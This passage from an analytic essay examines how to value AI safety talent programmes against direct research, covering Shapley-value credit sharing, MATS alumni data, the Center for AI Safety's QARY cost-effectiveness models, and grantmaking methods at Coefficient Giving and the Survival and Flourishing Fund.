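In his first week at university in 2015, Marius Hobbhahn received a copy of *Superintelligence*, a book about the dangers of very capable AI. In 2022 he began doing safety research on the side with a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund. He attended MATS in early 2023 and then founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. One respondent to the MATS survey said Apollo "would counterfactually not exist without MATS". The fund and the person who gave him the book might be able to say the same. All three could be right, but adding up their claims would count Apollo three times.

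The same thing could happen with the 2023 survey. The 25 influences in Bergal's table of common answers received 426 mentions from 329 people. Crediting an influence with a whole career for every mention would give a total of about 1.3 careers per respondent, even before counting partners and natural curiosity.

Shapley values divide the credit among contributors so that the shares add up to the total. Each contributor's share is the amount it adds when it arrives, averaged over every order in which the contributors could have arrived. For example, a university might have a student group and a fellowship, and the number of students who enter the field might depend on which of them is running.

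| Programmes running | Students who enter the field |
|---|---|
| Neither | 1 |
| Group only | 3 |
| Fellowship only | 2 |
| Both | 8 |

Together the programmes add seven students. Closing the group would lose six of them and closing the fellowship would lose five, so if each programme claimed the students lost by closing it, they could claim 11 between them. The Shapley value instead averages what each programme adds when it comes first and when it comes second. The group adds two students if it comes first and six if it comes second, so its value is four. The fellowship adds one or five, so its value is three, and the two values add up to seven.

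Double counting can lead to bad decisions. Suppose each student is worth £100,000, and separate funders pay £550,000 for the group and £450,000 for the fellowship. If each funder assumes the other programme will run anyway, the group appears to be worth £600,000 and the fellowship £500,000, so both seem worthwhile. But together the funders spend £1 million on seven students worth £700,000. With Shapley values, the group would be worth £400,000 and the fellowship £300,000, and both funders would see that their programme costs more than it is worth.

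Shapley values can also mislead. If the group will definitely continue, a new fellowship adds five students for £450,000 and is worth funding, although its Shapley value is only three. A funder should use the counterfactual figure when the other programme's future is settled, and consider the total when several decisions depend on each other. Funders should not apply both corrections in full, because the fellowship's five students already exclude everyone who would have come without it, and reducing the five again because the group helped would count the same doubt twice.

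Effective altruists use the term "meta trap" for the danger that a movement concentrates on growing itself and neglects the work it was meant to do. The multiplier argument can encourage this, because if recruiting one researcher doubles someone's impact, recruiting a recruiter might seem to multiply it further. But ten people who each recruit the next add no alignment research unless at least one of them eventually does some.

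### Recruits who might do harm

A recruit who ends up making AI systems more powerful may do more harm than good. When a commenter on Bergal's essay raised this concern, another replied with made-up numbers. If 10,000 people worked on AI capabilities and 1,000 on safety, a programme that added 500 to each group would improve the ratio from 10:1 to 7:1. The reply assumes the ratio is what matters. If the danger depends mainly on how quickly AI advances, the 500 extra capabilities researchers could still make things worse.

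The second commenter also cited MATS data to argue that only three alumni work on capabilities for every 100 who work on safety. But someone from MATS reported a ratio of one to eight, about four times as high. The lower figure comes from the 2024 alumni survey, in which 49 per cent of the 72 respondents said they worked or interned on alignment or on controlling AI systems, and 1.4 per cent, or one person, on capabilities.

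MATS originally published a figure of 7 per cent, then removed two people who had not completed the programme in the period the survey covered. It also excluded two of the remaining three because they had replied late. Adding the two late repliers back gives 4.1 per cent, which MATS considers unrepresentative because other alumni also replied late.

Even if the respondents were typical of all alumni, one person in 72 is compatible with a true share of up to about 7.5 per cent. Only 46 per cent of alumni responded, and those who had moved into capabilities work may have been less willing to tell a safety programme. The categories also overlap, since some safety team members at AI companies ticked both. The one-to-eight figure is probably the better guide because it comes from data that follow alumni over time, but the comment doesn't explain how MATS classified the jobs.

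A ratio of one to eight would still be good if safety jobs reliably made AI safer. In 2023 MATS estimated that one additional typical scholar working on safety was worth 5 to 10 additional typical capabilities researchers, partly because safety research had more easy gains left. The commenter from MATS now thinks the figure is probably closer to 100, though 10 would also be reasonable. MATS also believes that most of its scholars would have worked in AI anyway. If so, those who go into capabilities do little extra harm, and some of the others might have worked on capabilities without the programme.

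However, another commenter disputes the assumption about safety jobs. Methods that keep today's models well behaved might help companies advance faster and then fail on much more capable models. If each safety recruit did one unit of either good or harm, the net benefit of eight recruits would be eight units if all did good, two if three did harm, and minus two if five did harm. Data on job titles can't settle this, because the disagreement is about which research agendas help.

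A broader version of the objection is that people who worried about catastrophic risks helped lead to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. One commenter argued that capacity building has probably been strongly harmful so far if those companies count as results of it, though they weren't sure the companies should count.

Bergal replied that anyone who blames capacity building for the companies should also credit it with the whole movement to reduce catastrophic risks. She suspects that without that movement the world would have faced the same dangers with less awareness of them, and that any delay in AI progress would have been too short to help much. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, finds it plausible but not obvious that the net effect has been strongly negative. He thinks the movement's long public record of concern is valuable, and that its value may outweigh the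 harm from the companies' acceleration of AI.

Bergal and Habryka are right that the benefits and harms need the same standard of attribution, but nobody can observe what would have happened without the movement. The history is also weak evidence about a new programme because, as Bergal points out, AI now attracts so much money and interest from elsewhere that one more training course is unlikely to accelerate it noticeably.

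Uncertainty about whether a link is positive or negative needs different treatment from uncertainty about its size. If a funder doubts how many people Grant B's training programme will reach, halving the guess halves the estimate from 0.6 used results to 0.3. Discounts of this kind can't make the estimate negative, but uncertainty about the sign can. One MATS alumnus wrote that they probably wouldn't have gone into technical research without the programme, and was less than 70 per cent sure this was good. If each of Grant B's results has a 70 per cent chance of helping and a 30 per cent chance of doing equal harm, the grant's expected value is 0.6 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.24, just above Grant A's 0.2. With chances of 60 and 40 per cent, it falls to 0.12. With 45 and 55 per cent, it becomes −0.06, so expanding the programme would increase the expected harm.

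The log-scale formula for shrinkage doesn't work when outcomes can be negative, because negative numbers have no real logarithm. The funder has to average the good and bad outcomes directly. The same applies to Grant A if its research could advance capabilities.

Judging programmes individually may be more useful than discounting them all. Habryka believes some capacity building is predictably very good and some predictably very bad. His rough test is whether a programme sends people to places where the incentives favour building more powerful AI or gaining personal power, or to places where they favour helping others understand what is happening. Bergal likewise thinks that someone sceptical of the field's growth as a whole should still look for particular programmes worth supporting.

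### Whether recruits arrive in time

The multiplier argument is strongest when recruits have long careers ahead of them. If a researcher spends a year recruiting someone who then trains for a year before doing equally good research, the benefit depends on how long people can usefully do alignment research before AI systems take it over.

| Years left for human research | Years of research without recruiting | Years of research with recruiting | Multiplier |
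|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 77 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 17 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 5 | 7 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |

The commenter who guessed that half of next year's newcomers will never catch up with AI systems expects AI to outperform top human experts by 2028, and would already give less priority to the earliest stages of recruitment. Bergal accepts that short timelines weaken the case for reaching high-school students, but she has seen many people, including some university students, do useful work within a year of getting involved. If persuading someone takes a month and they are productive within a year of the first conversation, their work makes up for that month as long as human research continues for about 13 months.

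Some data from MATS support her claim about speed. Among scholars who completed the main programme and stayed for an extension in spring 2024, 61 per cent were working full-time on AI safety within five months, according to MATS, and another 22 per cent were doing some related work. The other 17 per cent had not found a job by December 2024. These percentages would fit a group of just 18 people. A third of the group were doing independent research, so working full-time on safety didn't always mean being hired by an organisation.

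AI systems are improving quickly at the kind of work newcomers often start with. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete delegated research tasks without help. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the rate rose from 13 per cent in March to 35 per cent in October for tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. For tasks of two to four hours, it doubled. Researchers also changed which tasks they delegated, so better choices of task may explain part of the improvement. Success varied by type of task. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives 79 per cent for monitoring training runs but 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models.

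OpenAI also asked 101 people how much of their team they would hypothetically give up for three months' access to the best agents. The median answer was 40 per cent, which is bad news for anyone hoping to be hired mainly to provide extra labour. But researchers still criticised the agents' judgement about what to investigate and complained about low-quality output. They credited people with a sample of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said the company's coding agent had helped produce key insights for the later GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that their own edge in ideas would last.

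More output from agents could also create work for people who can check it. OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results in October 2026. The next day, according to The Rundown AI, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Newcomers could help check such work if they learn enough to spot mistakes. The commenter with the 2028 forecast agrees that five years of experience isn't necessary, but expects that people without some background in AI safety will soon manage agents no better than another agent could.

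The value of training others depends largely on what they are trained to do. Another commenter on Bergal's essay argued that very little of the benefit from people in AI safety comes from their research, and that most comes from helping others understand the risks and what could be done about them. The first commenter conceded that the worry about newcomers falling behind applies much less to policy and communications. A further commenter expects donations from Anthropic's staff and investors to bring a lot of new money into the field. If that happens, newcomers may also be more valuable, because funders would be short of good people to support.

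Grant B's organisers should therefore estimate how soon their trainees will do useful work, rather than assume they will have full careers. If half of the trainees' results would come too late to matter, the programme's expected number of used results falls from 0.6 to 0.3. Training people to check AI-generated research might recover some of that loss if they start doing useful work within a year, but a two-year course that prepares students for a doctorate probably would not.

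## A worked case: the Center for AI Safety's estimates

In July 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published cost-effectiveness models of seven programmes meant to bring people into AI safety. The models estimate many of the uncertainties in training others, such as how able the recruits are, what they would have done anyway and how soon they produce anything. Their most striking estimate was that an evening event costing $5,200 was about 170 times as cost-effective as paying a talented scientist to do safety research.

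The Center for AI Safety doesn't seem to have updated its models, since their code repository, *AI safety cost-effectiveness*, held only three commits in early 2025. Nor does anyone seem to have checked the estimates against what participants went on to do. *Building the field of AI safety*, an index of essays on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists a September 2026 essay by Laura Thomas-Walters titled *Do AI safety talent programmes work? Nobody has run the study that would tell us*.

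### What a QARY measures

The Center measures benefits in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). One QARY is a 2,000-hour year of work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability for the machine-learning community who is at their most productive. The work has to be as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, which is research on making AI systems withstand inputs designed to fool them. Other work counts for more or less according to this formula:

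QARYs per participant = S × A × ∫₀⁶⁰ L(t) × R(t) × P(t) × D(t) × C(t) dt

S is a weight for the type of researcher, with a scientist counting as 1, a professor as 10, and an engineer or PhD student as 0.1. A is ability, with 1 as the average. The integral covers the 60 years after the programme starts. Inside it, L is the time spent on research, R is the relevance of that research, P is the person's productivity compared with their peak, D is a discount for research done later, and C is the chance that they are still working in AI.

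Relevance is the most contentious of these. The Center gives a relevance score of 10 to research on trojans (hidden behaviours that someone plants in a model and can trigger later), 100 to research on stopping AI systems from seeking power, and 0 to research with little bearing on safety. A professor of average ability who spends this year on trojans therefore produces about 10 × 10 = 100 QARYs.

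A programme's counterfactual benefit is its participants' total QARYs with the programme minus their total without it. Its cost-effectiveness is this benefit divided by its cost in millions of dollars.

### Two programmes in four stages

The programs in the Center for AI Safety's *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* include stipends for undergraduates who have found a safety research project. Those in the center's companion essay, *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023), include an informal gathering at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. Both essays start from simple assumptions and replace them in stages.

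| Stage | Stipends, QARYs per $1 million | NeurIPS social, QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Cost and number of participants | 560 | 34,000 |
| Type of researcher | 2,600 | 77,000 |
| Ability and relevance | 18,000 | 394,000 |
| Productivity, staying in AI and time discount | 340 | 29,000 |

For the stipends, the first stage assumes that each student has a 2 per cent chance of becoming a scientist and then doing 58 years of relevant research, which gives 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs per student. The programme has $48,000 to spend on students, and the Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Field Building* page puts each scholarship at $2,000, so the programme can fund 24 students, for a total of about 28 QARYs. The total cost is $50,000, which works out to about 560 QARYs per million dollars.

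The second stage replaces the 2 per cent with separate guesses about who will pursue safety seriously, get into a leading PhD programme and find a research job. The third adds the agendas that students will work on. The fourth divides the result by more than 50, mainly because students do most of their research many years later.

The figure for the social falls only 14-fold in the last stage because the attendees are already researchers. The peak of 394,000 has no meaning of its own because it depends on the order of the steps. If the Center had applied the time discount first, the running total would have stayed far below that number.

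For comparison, the Center modelled a scientist who receives $500,000 to work on trojans for a year instead of on something irrelevant to safety. The scientist has ten times average ability and the research has a relevance of 10, which gives 100 QARYs. Small deductions for time and productivity bring this down to 84, or about 170 per million dollars. So the stipends look twice as cost-effective as this baseline, and the social 170 times as cost-effective.

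### Where the 170-fold lead comes from

A commenter on the Center for AI Safety's essay looked up the social's inputs in the code. The average number of attendees was about 312, and the event raised the average relevance of their research from 0.206 to 0.257, an increase of 0.051. The stages in the table imply that the average attendee counts as 2.2 scientists, because some are professors, and that the discounts reduce 60 years of research to 4.3. The estimate is then a short chain:

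312 × 2.2 × 0.051 × 4.3 = 150 QARYs

Comparing each factor with the baseline shows what produces the lead.

| Factor | Social | Scientist | Effect on the social's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per person | $17 | $500,000 | × 30,000 |
| Scientist-equivalents per person | 2.2 | 1 | × 2.2 |
| Years of research after discounts | 4.3 | 0.84 | × 5.1 |
| Ability | 1 | 10 | ÷ 10 |
| Increase in relevance | 0.051 | 10 | ÷ 196 |
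| All together | | | × 170 |

The low cost per attendee, which the Center rounds to $15, affects the estimate far more than anything else. It is low because the organisers pay only for the evening, while universities and companies pay the attendees' salaries for decades. The baseline has to include the cost of a scientist for a whole year. The comparison is fair if the attendees would have drawn those salaries anyway, but other events may claim credit for the same change in their research.

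But the guessed shift in what people work on is tiny. An average increase of 0.051 is equivalent to about one attendee in 200, or 1.6 of the 312 attendees, moving from irrelevant research to trojans for the rest of their career while nobody else changes.

The Center for AI Safety got such figures by asking people who run these programmes what participants worked on before and after, then adjusting the answers for consistency. Its staff call this "not a robust method" for such an important number. They also counted anyone who stayed more than about five minutes as an attendee.

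The social's benefit is proportional to the shift, so it is easy to see how the result depends on it.

| The shift in relevance | QARYs per $1 million | Compared with the scientist |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 29,000 | 170 times |
| Half as large | 14,500 | 85 times |
| As published, but it disappears after a year | 5,800 | 34 times |
| A hundredth as large | 290 | 1.7 times |
| None | 0 | Worthless |

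The two programmes break even when the shift is about 0.0003, which is equivalent to a 1 per cent chance that the evening moves one average attendee to trojans research for life. Plenty of people would spend $5,200 on those odds, so the social plausibly beats the baseline, but the figure of 170 is much harder to believe.

One reason for doubt is a comparison with AI Safety Camp, where newcomers spend months on a research project. Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* estimates from survey data that the camp turned 7.9 per cent of participants into safety researchers, or 1.6 per cent if it converted none of those who didn't reply. The social's shift of 0.5 per cent is about a third of that lower figure, even though the social lasts only one evening.

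The Center's results also look odd when compared with each other. The social produces about 0.5 QARYs per attendee, which surprised the commenter, while MLSS, a summer course in machine-learning safety that the Center ran for undergraduates, produces about 0.1 per student. The model can produce this gap because the social's attendees are more senior and start sooner, but a reader who finds the gap absurd has good reason to re-examine the shift.

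### Research now or research later

The Center values research done a year from now at 20 per cent less than research done today. It argues that new research fields often grow exponentially at first, so early work is more neglected and has more influence on the field's direction. If interpretability had started a year earlier, for example, the field might now have 20 per cent more researchers. The Center considers a rate of 30 per cent plausible and says a shorter time until very advanced AI would also raise the rate.

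An undergraduate halfway through a degree needs roughly eight years to finish a PhD. At a discount of 20 per cent a year, research done eight years from now is worth 0.8⁸ = 0.17 times as much as research done today, so one year of research now is worth about six years of research then.

Others think the most useful safety research will need more advanced models and better concepts than anyone has yet. Someone who believes research gains 20 per cent in value with every year of delay would multiply by 1.2⁸ = 4.3 instead, and would value 0.23 years of research done eight years from now as much as a year done today. The two views differ 26-fold on the value of the same future work, even if they agree on how good the students are.

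The choice of discount rate hardly matters when comparing events for professionals, because their effects all start immediately, but it matters a great deal when comparing programmes for professionals with programmes for students. At very low rates, the stipends become the best of all the programmes. Raising the rate from 20 to 30 per cent would cut the value of research eight years away by two-thirds, but the social's total value by only a little over a third.

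A smooth discount also describes a deadline poorly. Suppose AI systems take over alignment research eight years after the programme. The social would keep 83 per cent of its value, because most of its discounted benefit comes early, but students who have just finished a PhD would lose their entire careers as professional researchers. Anyone who takes that possibility seriously cannot treat both programmes correctly with a single yearly rate.

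### Shrinking the lead

The social had the highest estimate of the seven programmes, so the optimizer's curse applies to it most. The shrinkage factor for Grant B's five uncertain links was 0.18. If the prior is centred on the baseline, the adjusted lead is:

170^0.18 = 2.5

The social is still ahead, but by 2.5 times. This figure is a median; the mean is about 4.3 times the baseline.

This result assumes, as for Grant B, that about two-thirds of programmes lie within a factor of 3.2 of the baseline and that the estimate is uncertain by a factor of 11.7. The median lead would be a factor of 11 if the prior were twice as wide on the log scale, and a factor of 1.3 if it were half as wide.

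Centring the prior on the baseline also favours the social. The four student programmes have a geometric mean of about 45 QARYs per million dollars. If that is typical of talent-pipeline work, the social's adjusted median is about 144, slightly below the baseline of 170. The four estimates are too noisy to settle where the prior should be centred, but a reasonable choice can reverse the order.

The calculation also treats the baseline as exactly known, though it is uncertain. One commenter on the Center's student essay couldn't find the assumption that the scientist has ten times average ability in the code. If the scientist had average ability, the baseline would fall to 17 and the social's raw lead would rise to 1,700. If the scientist kept working on trojans after the grant ended, as the Center assumes the social's converts do, the baseline would rise about fivefold.

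A more serious problem is that shrinking the final figure also reduces the cost and attendance estimates, which the organisers know fairly well. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #28*, a newsletter reviewing 2023, reports that about 300 researchers came to each of two socials that year, close to the 312 in the model. GiveWell's method would keep these numbers and cut only the shift. A reviewer who thought the shift was 100 times too high would get a lead of 1.7, close to the 2.5 from shrinkage, and could explain exactly which estimate they doubted.

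Even if the socials' lead is real, it is of limited use to a funder with a large budget. The $500,000 cost of one scientist would cover 96 such socials, and there aren't that many leading machine-learning conferences. The Center warns that socials scale less well than workshops. Its $110,000 NeurIPS workshop scored 3,300 QARYs per million dollars, while a hypothetical version with $75,000 less in prizes scored 7,000. The two versions produce 360 and 250 QARYs, so the last $75,000 buys 110 QARYs, or about 1,500 per million dollars. A funder deciding whether to expand the workshop should use that figure rather than the average.

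### Long chains that lost

The Atlas Fellowship, a ten-day programme with scholarships for high-school students, scored 4.7 QARYs per million dollars, and MLSS scored 19. Both are well below the scientist's 170, although their chains from a teenager or an undergraduate to a useful result are longer than the social's. A typical student group at a leading university scored 140.

So multiplying many guesses doesn't automatically favour training. Atlas cost $9 million, or roughly $80,000 for each of the approximately 110 students the model implies it had, and their research was furthest in the future. MLSS was cheaper but barely changed what its students later studied. The Center had no obvious motive to give its own course a low estimate, though it had already discontinued the course when it made the estimate.

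These low scores are as suspect as the social's high one. The organisers of Atlas were too busy to discuss the inputs, so the Center for AI Safety leaned towards optimism wherever it was very unsure. It also counted only technical safety research, although Atlas had broader aims. The same shrinkage that cuts the social's lead to 2.5 times raises Atlas from 1/36 of the baseline to about 1/2, and MLSS from 1/9 to 2/3. It narrows the gap between the best and worst programmes from about 6,000-fold to about fivefold.

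### The case for publishing the numbers anyway

The Center describes the analysis as a starting point for discussion and says the models should support decisions without determining them. Most inputs were first guesses made "following a short moment of thought". The models leave out interactions between programmes and assign no value to work by politicians, lobbyists or military leaders. They also depend on the Center's opinion of which agendas matter. A prize for research on power-seeking, with a relevance of 100, scored 9,900, while a very similar prize for trojans research scored 390. The Center estimates that switching between two plausible views of relevance could change a result more than a thousandfold.

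The Center argues that explicit models help an organisation see which assumptions a decision depends on and what it should find out next. They also help people who disagree find the source of their disagreement, such as the discount rate. The Center chose QARYs over an estimate of how much each programme reduces the risk of catastrophe because people can check the number of researchers and their topics much sooner. It invited critics to publish their own models.

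The comments support this to some extent. Because the code was public, the commenter who examined the social could see that the shift had been calculated for 400 attendees while the model expected about 312. Correcting the mismatch would raise the benefit by 28 per cent, which is trivial compared with the uncertainty about the shift itself, but nobody could have found it in an unexplained judgement that socials are good value. Another commenter asked which inputs came from evidence and which from the Center's own views. Without that information, a reader can't tell which links to discount.

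It is harder to say whether the models changed any decisions. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) linked to the student analysis in April 2024 while looking for someone to co-found a project supporting AI safety groups. CEA called such groups among the most promising efforts to build the field, which is more favorable than the model's estimate of 140 against a baseline of 170.

The Center recommended that future assessments compare participants' research before and after a programme with that of a control group. This is feasible for the stipends, since each student's career is a large part of the result, but it would be very difficult for the social. If the guess is right and an average of 1.6 attendees switch to trojans research, about one social in five would convert nobody, and ordinary changes of topic among the other 310 attendees would hide the effect. An evaluator would have to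 pool many events to learn whether the shift is anywhere near 0.051, and could probably never rule out a shift of 0.0003, at which the social breaks even.

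## How funders divide money between training and research

Large funders of AI safety work talk about expected value, but unlike the Center for AI Safety, they seldom choose between training and research by multiplying out the steps of a causal chain. They rely mostly on staff judgement, separate budgets, minimum standards and panels of advisers. These methods can help or hurt a grant whose benefits depend on a long causal chain, usually without anyone deciding how much to discount it.

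### Who has the money

Coefficient Giving is by far the largest funder. Its public AI safety grants came to about $400 million in 2025, and in May 2026 it expected to give about $1 billion to AI work that year. Two months earlier, its chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote in the *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026, because he would put long-term growth ahead of growth that year if the two conflicted.

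| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Macroscopic Ventures | 30 | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | 34 | 20–40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 15–25 (first round) |
| Manifund | 6 | 6 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 3 | At least 2 |

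Many of these figures are rough. The one for Longview Philanthropy assumes that it keeps up its pace from the first half of 2026. Some money appears twice because the Long-Term Future Fund planned to give about $2 million through Lightcone Commons. Longview mainly advises wealthy donors, but smaller donors can give to its pooled fund, which received $1.5 million from 2,171 people in 2025.

Coefficient's share of the total falls from about three-quarters in 2025 to a little over half in 2026. That should make the field less exposed to one organisation's mistakes, provided the newer funders don't copy its judgements.

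Training and research also compete with other uses of the money. Founders Pledge, for example, made five grants in the first half of 2026, some to help regulators that have the authority to test advanced AI models but lack the means.

### An almost even split at Coefficient

Coefficient's technical safety team gave $157 million across more than 200 grants in 2025, up from $46 million in 2024. Its capacity-building team gave more than $150 million. That team has 11 people, a third of Coefficient's AI grantmaking staff, according to Asya Bergal in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. The totals aren't strictly comparable, since capacity building also covers other catastrophic risks, but they suggest that training and technical research receive similar amounts.

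Nobody seems to have calculated that this is the right split. In 2021, Bergal judged that capacity building had several times as much impact, but she relied on intuition and says she has no rigorous method of comparison.

Berger's letter helps explain why the gap has since narrowed. When Coefficient began funding AI safety in 2015, the field had few people and no clear strategy, so most of the money went to talent pipelines and young research centres. By early 2025, more capable AI systems had made experimental safety research easier to do. Coefficient concluded that technical progress was no longer limited by a lack of promising research directions, but by a lack of money and talent. Having more good projects to fund makes research grants more valuable, but the talent shortage is also a reason to fund training.

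Buck Shlegeris was unsure whether MATS or his own Redwood Research had the better approach, but he called MATS "at the very least competitive". He also encourages Redwood's staff to spend some of their time on capacity building. This supports doing more capacity building at the margin, but not necessarily giving it half the budget.

A commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* thought fear of failure was stopping people in research and policy jobs from starting training programmes, and proposed that Coefficient insure them. It would promise $2,000 to $5,000 a month for up to five years to anyone it had encouraged to start a programme who then failed and couldn't find another decent job. The maximum payout per person would be $120,000 to $300,000, though the commenter expected most claims to last only a few months.

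### Accepting long odds

Coefficient Giving describes its approach as hits-based giving, which means accepting many failures for the sake of a few enormous successes. In the 2016 essay that introduced the idea, the funder, then called Open Philanthropy, said it was open to work "more than 90% likely to fail" if the expected value was high enough. The current version, *Hits-Based Giving*, compares two $1 million grants, one certain to prevent 500 premature deaths and the other with a 10 per cent chance of preventing 5,000 and otherwise achieving nothing. Coefficient considers them equally promising.

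That follows from the definition of expected value, but in practice nobody knows the 10 per cent figure. Coefficient suspects that its models and intuitions are "more often optimistic than pessimistic" and treats this as a practical reason to favour less risky grants. In effect, it applies an informal discount to risky grants rather than to noisy estimates. A training programme that will almost certainly produce something would escape the discount even if the estimate of its value were unreliable.

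Staff rarely assign a probability to every outcome. They often ask how much good a project would do if it fully achieved its long-term goals, and how much damage it could do if it were badly misguided. Considering the best case can make a project with a long causal chain look better than it is. In the best case, Grant A, the year of research, produces one result that gets used. For Grant B, the training programme, ten people change career as expected and each produces a result that gets used. This makes B look ten times as good as A, rather than three times as good as it did under the full chain, because the best case ignores three of B's doubtful links and only two of A's. Grant investigators at Coefficient also forecast the odds of success, which should correct for some of this.

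To support the approach, Coefficient cites the Rockefeller Foundation, which funded the agricultural research behind the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick, who funded the research behind the contraceptive pill. These cases prove that hits happen, but they can't be used to estimate how often, because nobody writes case studies of the forgotten grants that looked just as promising.

MATS is a similar example in AI safety. Coefficient first funded what became MATS in 2019, with a $250,000 grant to a side project run by Stanford students. The first cohort had five fellows. MATS now trains around 100 people at a time and reports that more than 80 per cent of its alumni work full-time on AI safety and security. If one in 40 such grants turned out like this, each success would have cost $10 million, which might still be a bargain. Berger says that many of the most important grantees didn't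 look that way at first, which suggests that a careful estimate of the causal chain in 2019 wouldn't have identified them.

Some kinds of capacity building depend more than others on rare successes. Bergal finds that a few books, blogs and videos have enormous influence while most reach hardly anyone. Courses and events can have a sizeable effect without being exceptional. A funder therefore has more reason to expect a typical result from Grant B than from, say, a new video channel.

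### Separate budgets and minimum returns

Coefficient also practises worldview diversification, which means it divides its money among several broad approaches to doing good, each based on different moral and empirical assumptions. Berger has said that the optimizer's curse is a problem for Coefficient too, and that this is one of many reasons he finds the policy attractive.

The policy limits the damage that one inflated estimate can do. If someone calculates that AI safety is 1,000 times as cost-effective as global health, global health still keeps its budget, much as cluster thinking would cap the influence of an uncertain argument. But the policy only protects one budget from another. Grants A and B are both in the AI safety budget, so an exaggerated estimate for B could still divert money from A.

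Coefficient has tried to equalise marginal returns within each budget, and sometimes between budgets. If the next dollar would do more good in one place than another, money should move there until the returns are equal. This requires at least a rough common measure for training and research. Berger now wants staff to worry less about the marginal dollar and more about building organisations to fill important gaps. He says that once someone had found a founder, many of Coefficient's best grants were far above the standard for funding, so precise comparisons would have added little.

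That standard is a minimum expected return, which Coefficient calls its bar. A bar makes it easier to decide on a grant that is hard to assess, but it doesn't correct errors in the estimated return. A high bar can even favour long chains. Suppose research and training grants have the same spread of true value, with about 95 per cent of them within a factor of 10 of the typical value, and the estimates are as noisy as those for Grants A and B. If the bar is ten times the typical value, about 2 per cent of grants of either kind have a true value above it, but about 12 per cent of research grants and 20 per cent of training grants have estimates above it.

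The remedy is to shrink each estimate before comparing it with the bar. A research grant would need a raw estimate of 7 times typical to reach an adjusted median of just twice typical, and a training grant would need 47 times typical. No funder in the table is known to set separate hurdles for research and training in this way.

### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose money comes mainly from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, uses a method called the S-process. Advisers called recommenders each estimate how the value of giving an applicant another dollar changes as its funding grows. Software then simulates the recommenders taking turns to give small sums to the applicants where they value the next dollar most. Tallinn decides how much to defer to each recommender and can adjust the final amounts.

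An applicant to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) doesn't need a consensus, since one enthusiastic recommender with enough money can fund it. According to the *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, SFF had twelve recommenders that year, in a main group of six and two groups of three that focused on freedom and fairness. It also created an artificial recommender by averaging everyone's judgements equally.

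| Recipient | Main ($000) | Freedom ($000) | Fairness ($000) | Average ($000) | Total ($000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS (training) | 289 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 289 |
| PIBBSS (fellowships and research) | 12 | 1,002 | 0 | 0 | 1,014 |
| AI Safety Camp (training) | 0 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| METR (testing AI models) | 192 | 265 | 15 | 76 | 548 |
| Palisade Research | 477 | 441 | 0 | 216 | 1,133 |
| Eisenstat Research Program | 251 | 195 | 0 | 147 | 593 |

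The three programmes that train people each received all or nearly all of their money from one group. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation, also got 97 per cent of its $1.6 million from one group, the freedom group. A recommender may give nothing to a programme they value, because an additional dollar is worth less once someone else has funded it.

Together the three received about 4 per cent of the $34.33 million that SFF recommended. This figure doesn't measure the share SFF spends on training, because SFF doesn't sort its grants into training and research, other recipients also teach people, and almost all of PIBBSS's money depended on matching donations from others. MATS may also have received little because Coefficient already supports it.

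The S-process has no set discount for long chains. Recommenders can mark down an uncertain project but don't have to. The method caps the influence of people rather than arguments, so someone convinced by a speculative chain can direct only the money that Tallinn routes through them. That cap is flexible, as SFF had expected the freedom group to direct $2 million to $4 million, and it directed $14 million.

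Relying on enthusiasts also worsens the optimizer's curse. If twelve people judge one project independently and each is typically off by a factor of 3, the highest judgement will be about six times too high. Discussion among recommenders should reduce this error, unless the enthusiast persuades the others. The averaged recommender is less vulnerable, but it directed only about a tenth of the money.

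Applicants can gain by exaggerating, too. In the version of the software SFF used in 2021, the value of each additional dollar fell by default in a straight line, reaching zero at the most an applicant could use. Suppose recommenders stop giving once the next dollar is worth half as much as the first. An applicant that could use $200,000 would get $100,000, while one that persuaded them it could use $400,000 would get $200,000. A training programme can easily claim to need more money by promising to admit more people.

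Recommenders have little time to check applications. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, the blogger thezvi reports that the 2026 round had over 200 applications, even after an initial filter, and that SFF expects about 30 hours' work from each recommender, or about nine minutes per application. He has consistently spent longer than that, sometimes several times as long, and still felt short of time. After his first round, in 2021, he thought there was too much money for the available projects, but in 2026 he would happily have seen his choices receive vastly more.

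Lightcone Commons, which Oliver Habryka launched in 2026, opens the S-process to many funders. Funders and evaluators rank how they would spend their money, moving to the next project once another dollar would do more good there (Habryka 2026, *Lightcone Commons*). Funders can also rank evaluators this way and let them choose the projects. Nobody has to state how many researchers or results a grant will produce, so estimating the causal chain is optional.

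Evaluators there don't have to look at every application. This should give them time to examine the ones they understand, but it may also mean that only people who already like a type of work assess it. Evaluators receive 2 per cent of the money funders give on their recommendation, whether or not the grants succeed, but funders can stop following an evaluator whose choices turn out badly.

### The dispute over scarce grantmakers

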